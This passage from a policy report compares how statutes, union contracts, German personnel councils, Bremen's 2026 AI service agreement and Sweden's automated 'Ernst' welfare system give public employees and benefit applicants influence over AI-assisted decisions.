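| Collective agreement | Employees directly, and the public indirectly | The union, usually through arbitration | By negotiating a change, waiting for it to expire, or removing the union's legal right to bargain |
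| Statute | Employees, the public or both | Whoever the statute authorizes, which may include courts, regulators, unions or applicants | By passing a new statute |

The clearest advantage of a statute is that it can protect more people. Suppose a state law required a trained caseworker to review every AI-recommended denial and voided any unreviewed denial. A rejected applicant could then raise the missing review in her own appeal, which a collective agreement normally doesn't let her do. The law would also apply in offices with no union and in states that don't let public employees bargain.

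But if a statute named no penalty and gave applicants no right to complain, an agency could break it with few consequences. Caseworkers are also more likely than applicants to notice a breach, so a labor contract may lead to a complaint when a statute alone would not.

Contracts such as Pennsylvania's side letter are harder to undo than memos, but only as long as the labor law that supports them stays in force. Once the president removed an agency from the federal labor statute's coverage, the government could argue that the agency's union contract no longer applied. State contracts may have somewhat better protection because the US Constitution restricts state laws that impair existing contracts, though courts allow exceptions. A state could still wait for the contract to expire and prohibit a new one with the same terms.

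Ruth's union would benefit most from having both a statute and a contract. The statute could require review of denials and give applicants a remedy, while the contract could set her caseload, protect her from punishment for honest overrides and let the union take violations to an arbitrator. If a later government canceled the contract, applicants would keep their legal right to a review, but Ruth might again have only a minute or two for each file.

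## Do European public employees have stronger rights over AI?

German public authorities need the consent of an elected staff body before they introduce certain kinds of technology, whereas a US federal agency can usually decline to bargain over the technology it chooses. Through that body, employees at a German federal agency might be able to delay an AI tool before it came into use, without first winning a contract clause on AI.

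Germans call this staff body a personnel council. Nearly everyone who works at an authority can vote for it, including people who don't belong to a union. Unions negotiate pay separately. The council can also sign binding service agreements with the authority on subjects such as IT. Council members keep their salaries, and larger authorities must release some of them from their normal work. The Bundestag's *Drucksache 19/26820*, the bill for the federal law that took effect in June 2021, provides for one full-time council member at an authority with 300 to 600 employees and 11 at one with 10,000.

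### When does an authority need consent?

Co-determination, the right to give or refuse consent, applies only to subjects that the law lists. One of them is technical equipment "intended" to monitor employees' behavior or performance. German courts have long read this to include equipment capable of such monitoring, even if managers don't plan to use it that way.

Most of the law's rules date from 1974, and the police union GdP has complained about their age and asked for an update, but this rule covers much modern software. The civil service federation dbb (2020) pointed out that newer programs often let an office track each customer's case. Anyone who can see a case's progress can also see how the employee in charge is performing. Ruth's tool would probably record when she opened a file and whether she accepted the recommendation, so her agency would need the council's consent.

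The head of the agency describes the plan and asks the council to agree. The council can demand written reasons and has ten working days to answer, or three in urgent cases. Unless it refuses in time and explains why, the plan legally counts as approved. Ten working days isn't long to study an AI system, but the agency must also inform the council fully and early enough for it to do its job.

### What happens if the council refuses?

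The dispute can go through higher levels of the administration to a conciliation board, which has a neutral chair and members chosen by each side. The board resembles an interest arbitration panel, except that it rules on one measure instead of a whole contract. In Bavaria, which has its own law for state and local employees, the board decides by majority and can grant a side part of what it wants. Its decision binds both sides, with some exceptions (Gesetze Bayern's *BayPVG*). Such a board might approve Ruth's tool on the condition that supervisors never see how often each caseworker overrides it.

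According to the dbb, federal boards can only make recommendations on some subjects. They have traditionally been able to make decisions about monitoring technology.

Even then, a ministry may make the final decision. The draft of the 2021 law let the highest authority overturn a board's decision in matters essential to governmental power. The government wanted officials who answer to parliament to keep the final say, according to the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Novellierung des Bundespersonalvertretungsgesetzes* (2021). GdP opposed this power and doubted the practical relevance of the 1995 Constitutional Court ruling behind it. In a statement published by the Deutscher Bundestag, the union federation DGB proposed a fallback of a four-week deadline for overturning a decision and a duty to give written reasons.

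The override partly addresses the objection that bargaining with public employees subverts democracy, because elected officials can still prevail on the most important matters. But it may also be easiest to use on the systems that affect the public most. A ministry would struggle to argue that shift-scheduling software is essential to governing, but it could more plausibly make that argument about software that decides who receives benefits.

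Central purchasing may weaken the councils too. In *Beschluss 5 P 5.23* (2025), a pay case under the old law, Germany's highest administrative court (BVerwG) limited co-determination to matters within a single top authority's area. If one ministry ordered an AI tool for the whole federal government, the same reasoning might leave no council able to refuse it. The 2021 bill let the ministries' main councils comment on digital projects that cross departments, which is much weaker than a right to refuse consent.

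### Software for questioning asylum seekers

A dispute at Germany's federal migration office shows how software that affects the public can fall outside the monitoring rule. From April 8, 2019, clerks at 23 arrival centers and 33 branch offices asked adult asylum seekers about their border crossings, transport, routes and reasons for choosing Germany. A program, which wasn't AI, guided the clerks through the questions. The office used the answers to process asylum claims and to study migration routes.

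The office didn't ask for the personnel council's consent, so the council sued. An appeals court in Munich ruled for the office (VGH München, *Beschluss v. 05.04.2022*, 2022). By then the council had conceded that the monitoring rule didn't apply. All the clerks' entries reached the database through one shared user account, so the program stored nothing about who had asked the questions. The council alleged that the office had left out the usual access records to get around the council's rights.

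The council also argued that the program raised the amount of work expected of employees, which is another subject on the list. The court disagreed, because the clerks had no quota and the office had dropped a different interview at the same time. The council then cited two service agreements on IT, but the court held that such agreements can't add to the co-determination rights in the federal statute.

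None of these arguments depended on whether the program recorded asylum seekers' journeys correctly. After an update in October 2019, clerks had to choose preset answers from menus instead of typing their own. If an asylum seeker's route didn't fit the menu, the file might contain an error that later made the person look dishonest. The court examined the menus only to decide whether they affected the clerks' well-being or performance, and found them very easy to use.

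The ruling came almost three years after the office introduced the program. If the council had won, it could have demanded the missing consent procedure even though the program was already running, since the office could still reverse the change. But the court could consider only the current version, because the update had replaced the one the council had objected to.

### Does the monitoring rule protect the public?

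The right to refuse consent can help indirectly. Ruth's council could refuse because the tool tracks her work, then use the negotiations to ask for a trial period or more time per file. The agency would have a reason to listen, because it couldn't launch the tool until the dispute was over. Her American union might have to wait until after the launch to bargain over the effects.

But the agency could also stop the tool from recording what each caseworker does. The council might then lose its right to refuse, while the families would get the same recommendations. Removing the records could even make oversight worse, because an auditor would need them to discover, for example, that a supervisor had approved 200 denials in an hour.

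The rule may not cover full automation either. When a tool denies claims without a caseworker, there is no caseworker's performance to record, even though such tools most need outside scrutiny.

The rule on increased work might suit Ruth better, because she has to check 60 denials a day. The Munich court said the rule can apply when employees must do more tasks of the same quality in a fixed time. Her council could therefore have a say over a quota that a US federal agency could refuse to negotiate. A clerk with no quota would have a weaker claim, as the migration case shows.

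Berlin's main personnel council influenced the choice of police body cameras, which record the public. *HPR aktuell* (2026), a newsletter from the council (Hauptpersonalrat Berlin), reports that the council passed on employees' comments while the city tested different models, and that the city consequently bought a camera with a longer battery life instead of the cheapest one. Police employees also wanted the camera to save the 60 seconds before an officer starts recording, up from 30.

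A longer recording might show what led to a use of force, which would help both officers and the people they stop. But the council also signed an agreement meant to keep the cameras from being used to check employees' performance and behavior. If Berlin applies the agreement strictly, misconduct could become harder to find, as it did when Seattle dropped its camera software.

### Bremen's AI agreement

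Bremen, a small city-state in northern Germany, has had a service agreement on AI since May 1, 2026. The finance senator and the chair of the general personnel council concluded the agreement, Freie Hansestadt Bremen's *Dienstvereinbarung für den Einsatz von Künstlicher Intelligenz (KI) im bremischen öffentlichen Dienst* (2026), which covers the public service of both the state and the city. In a circular to employees, Gesamtpersonalrat Bremen's *Rundschreiben Nr. 12* (2026), the council calls it the first agreement of its kind by a German state.

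Some individual authorities had prepared for AI earlier. Representatives of Stuttgart's city employees said their service agreement was ready for self-optimizing systems, although the city then had only a fairly simple telephone bot (Bund-Verlag (2023)). A ministry in Saxony-Anhalt included a section on AI in its 2024 IT agreement (MWU Sachsen-Anhalt (2024)). Berlin's main council was negotiating a statewide agreement in February 2026 and expected to conclude it that spring.

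Bremen's agreement lets the state use AI only in processes where people can control it and make the final decision. It cites the state constitution, which ranks human beings above technology and machines. Unlike Pennsylvania's side letter, the agreement isn't limited to generative AI, so it would cover many tools that produce a risk score.

The duty may be weaker than Pennsylvania's, however, because the agreement guarantees the *possibility* of human control. If Ruth worked in Bremen and never opened a file, her agency might argue that she could have done so. The council uses stronger language in its circular, which tells employees that people ultimately make the decisions. The agreement also forbids employees to adopt "obviously implausible" results. Under that rule, Ruth would have to reject a pay stub showing a monthly income of €900,000, but perhaps not a total in which the tool had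 counted a pay stub twice.

The agreement doesn't require Bremen to measure a tool's accuracy before using it. The state government must identify risks in advance, take suitable measures such as training, and take objections into account. To prevent discrimination, it will check the source of training data "where possible" and involve officials responsible for equality and disability. Those officials might spot a problem, but knowing the data's source doesn't reveal how often the finished tool rejects eligible people.

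Bremen will publish each AI application's name, purpose, method and risk assessment in a central register. Someone applying for benefits could check it to see whether the office has an AI tool, even if the caseworker never mentions it. The required entries don't include an error rate. The city also doesn't have to tell people about AI it uses only as an aid, such as in research or background processes, so a denial letter might not mention that an AI tool recommended the denial.

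The council and the finance department will review the agreement every year because AI is changing quickly. Either side can end it at the end of any calendar year by giving three months' notice. Notice given by the end of September 2026 would have ended it after eight months.

Anyone affected by an AI system, including people outside the workforce, can complain to an antidiscrimination office if they suspect discrimination, a right that labor agreements rarely include. The office must handle complaints promptly and transparently, but the agreement doesn't give it the power to reverse a decision or suspend a tool. An applicant wrongly rejected for a reason other than discrimination would still need a normal appeal.

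Changes to employees' work must not leave them worse off, and managers may not use AI to monitor their performance. Hamburg's 2018 IT agreement goes further by ruling out compulsory redundancies (DGB Nord, 2018).

Bremen also accepts liability for AI errors, provided that employees follow its rules. The circular leaves out this condition when it tells employees that they aren't liable for the mistakes of "hallucinating" or badly trained systems. A caseworker who relied on that summary might miss the condition, as well as the ban on adopting implausible results. Bremen's terms are still much better for employees than San José's offer, which put the responsibility on them.

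### The 2022 agreement for central governments

The European Union also has an agreement between unions and employers on digital work in central government. TUNED, a delegation of public-sector unions, and EUPAE, which represents government employers, signed it on October 6, 2022. CESI's *EU social dialogue*, an announcement from one of the union organizations behind TUNED, lists employees' rights to telework, disconnect from work, receive training and have their personal data protected. It says telework must be voluntary and reversible.

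The agreement also includes the principle that humans stay in control of AI. If detailed rules backed it up, this principle could support a caseworker's demand for a real chance to check an AI recommendation. The agreement covers only central governments, so it excludes the local offices that run much of Europe's social assistance.

The two sides asked the European Commission to have their agreement made into binding EU law. Under the EU treaties, this can happen only if the Commission proposes it to the member states' governments. The Commission had refused to do so for an earlier TUNED–EUPAE agreement on informing and consulting government employees, and in 2021 the EU's highest court confirmed that it was entitled to refuse.

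As of early December 2026, the EU does not appear to have turned the digitalization agreement into law. The agreement's signatories can still carry it out through national procedures. But a caseworker in a country that ignored it would have little chance of enforcing it in court, and an applicant would have even less.

### A welfare robot called Ernst

In a rare case, a union in Sweden investigated an automated system that decided on benefits for the public. In about 2017, Trelleborg, a southern city of 40,000, became the first Swedish municipality to fully automate some decisions in its social services. It named the software Ernst and introduced it as a "digital co-worker".

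AlgorithmWatch's *Central authorities slow to react as Sweden's cities embrace automation of welfare* describes how the software worked. First-time applicants for financial aid met a caseworker, then had to reapply every month. If they reapplied online, the software compared their income and expenses with the previous month's, checked records from other agencies, and approved or rejected the application under fixed rules. If their situation had changed significantly, it passed the case to a person. By early 2020 it was handling about one in three of these monthly applications, some in less than a minute.

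The municipality argued that everyone still got an individual assessment, because a caseworker had seen them at the start and would see any major change. That makes sense if the original assessment was correct and the software detects the changes that matter. The municipality also reported paying out less in aid after it introduced the software and reassigned staff. The savings alone don't show whether more people had found work or the system had wrongly turned some away.

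Swedish employers must negotiate with a union before making an important change, but they can go ahead without an agreement. Simon Vinge, chief economist of Akademikerförbundet SSR, a union that represents social workers, asked the city in June 2018 how Ernst made its decisions and didn't get a satisfactory answer. In September 2019 he complained to the Parliamentary Ombudsman, who investigates public authorities, and then received some screenshots and a flow chart.

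Vinge argued that this fell short of the "meaningful information" about automated decisions that European data protection law requires. He said he still didn't know which factors led to a rejection. Trelleborg replied that it had provided everything it was asked for. Kaun (2020) also reports that the union got a decision tree and a screenshot, while a journalist got the source code.

That journalist, Freddi Ramel, asked for the code under Sweden's freedom of information law. Trelleborg claimed it was a trade secret, but a court ordered its release. The code consisted of 136,000 lines of rules in 127 files, some of them apparently out of date. Readers could slowly work out part of the decision process, but couldn't be certain of the rules without the data the software used. Vinge thought that access to the code changed nothing without a clear explanation from the city.

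The code also contained the names and social security numbers of about 250 people, and Trelleborg began investigating how they got there. Outside scrutiny uncovered this serious fault, though it concerned privacy and not whether anyone had received the right amount of aid.

The union had the expertise to ask good questions and could keep asking them for more than a year, which few applicants could do while waiting for rent money. It also had a professional interest in the software. Lupita Svensson, a social work researcher at Lund University, told AlgorithmWatch that many social workers saw it as a threat to their profession. But Ramel succeeded by using a right that belongs to the public, so an applicant or an aid organization could have used it too.

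In Kungsbacka, another Swedish town, 12 of the 16 social workers resigned in protest when the town introduced the Trelleborg model in 2018, and most never returned. A local union representative said the workers doubted that automated decisions were legal and feared that a narrow focus on employment would overlook problems such as children's welfare. By early 2020 Kungsbacka had still not fully automated its decisions. The protest may have contributed to the delay, but legal doubts could also explain it. Applicants also lost experienced caseworkers when the staff resigned.

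Akademikerförbundet SSR's *Din kollega har blivit en algoritm* ("Your colleague has become an algorithm", 2023) gives local representatives questions to ask about automated tasks and decisions. In 2025 the union copublished *Algorithmic Rule* (Vinge and Fjaestad, 2025), a book with chapters on benefit systems and on a miscoded algorithm that assigned Gothenburg pupils to schools.

### Did stronger rights correct any decisions?

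The table applies the three tests from the start to each arrangement.

| Arrangement | Does it reach decisions about the public? | Can a reviewer change the result? | Who can complain, and with what remedy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| German federal monitoring rule | Only if the software can also monitor employees | The rule doesn't address this | The council can refuse consent and go to court |
| Bremen's agreement | Yes | A person must be able to make the final decision, but has no guaranteed time for it | Affected people can report discrimination, with no stated power to reverse the result |
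| TUNED and EUPAE agreement | In principle, in central government | Humans stay in control, without detailed rules | Signatories depend on national procedures unless the EU makes it law |
| Trelleborg's automated decisions | Yes | Caseworkers handle cases the software can't, but don't check its other decisions | The union complained to the Ombudsman and received a partial explanation |

German councils clearly have more power over timing than most American unions. Yet the migration office kept its software, and the union's pressure in Trelleborg produced documents but no reported change to any benefit decision. Employees had the clearest influence on Berlin's body cameras, and they had it before the city chose a system, when changes are usually cheapest.

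A council's successes may also be hard to find. If Ruth's council persuaded her agency to abandon a bad tool during their first meeting, there might be no court case or press release, and families would never learn about the errors they had avoided. Bremen's register could make some of these successes easier to trace. If an AI application disappeared from the list after an annual review, a journalist could ask the city why.
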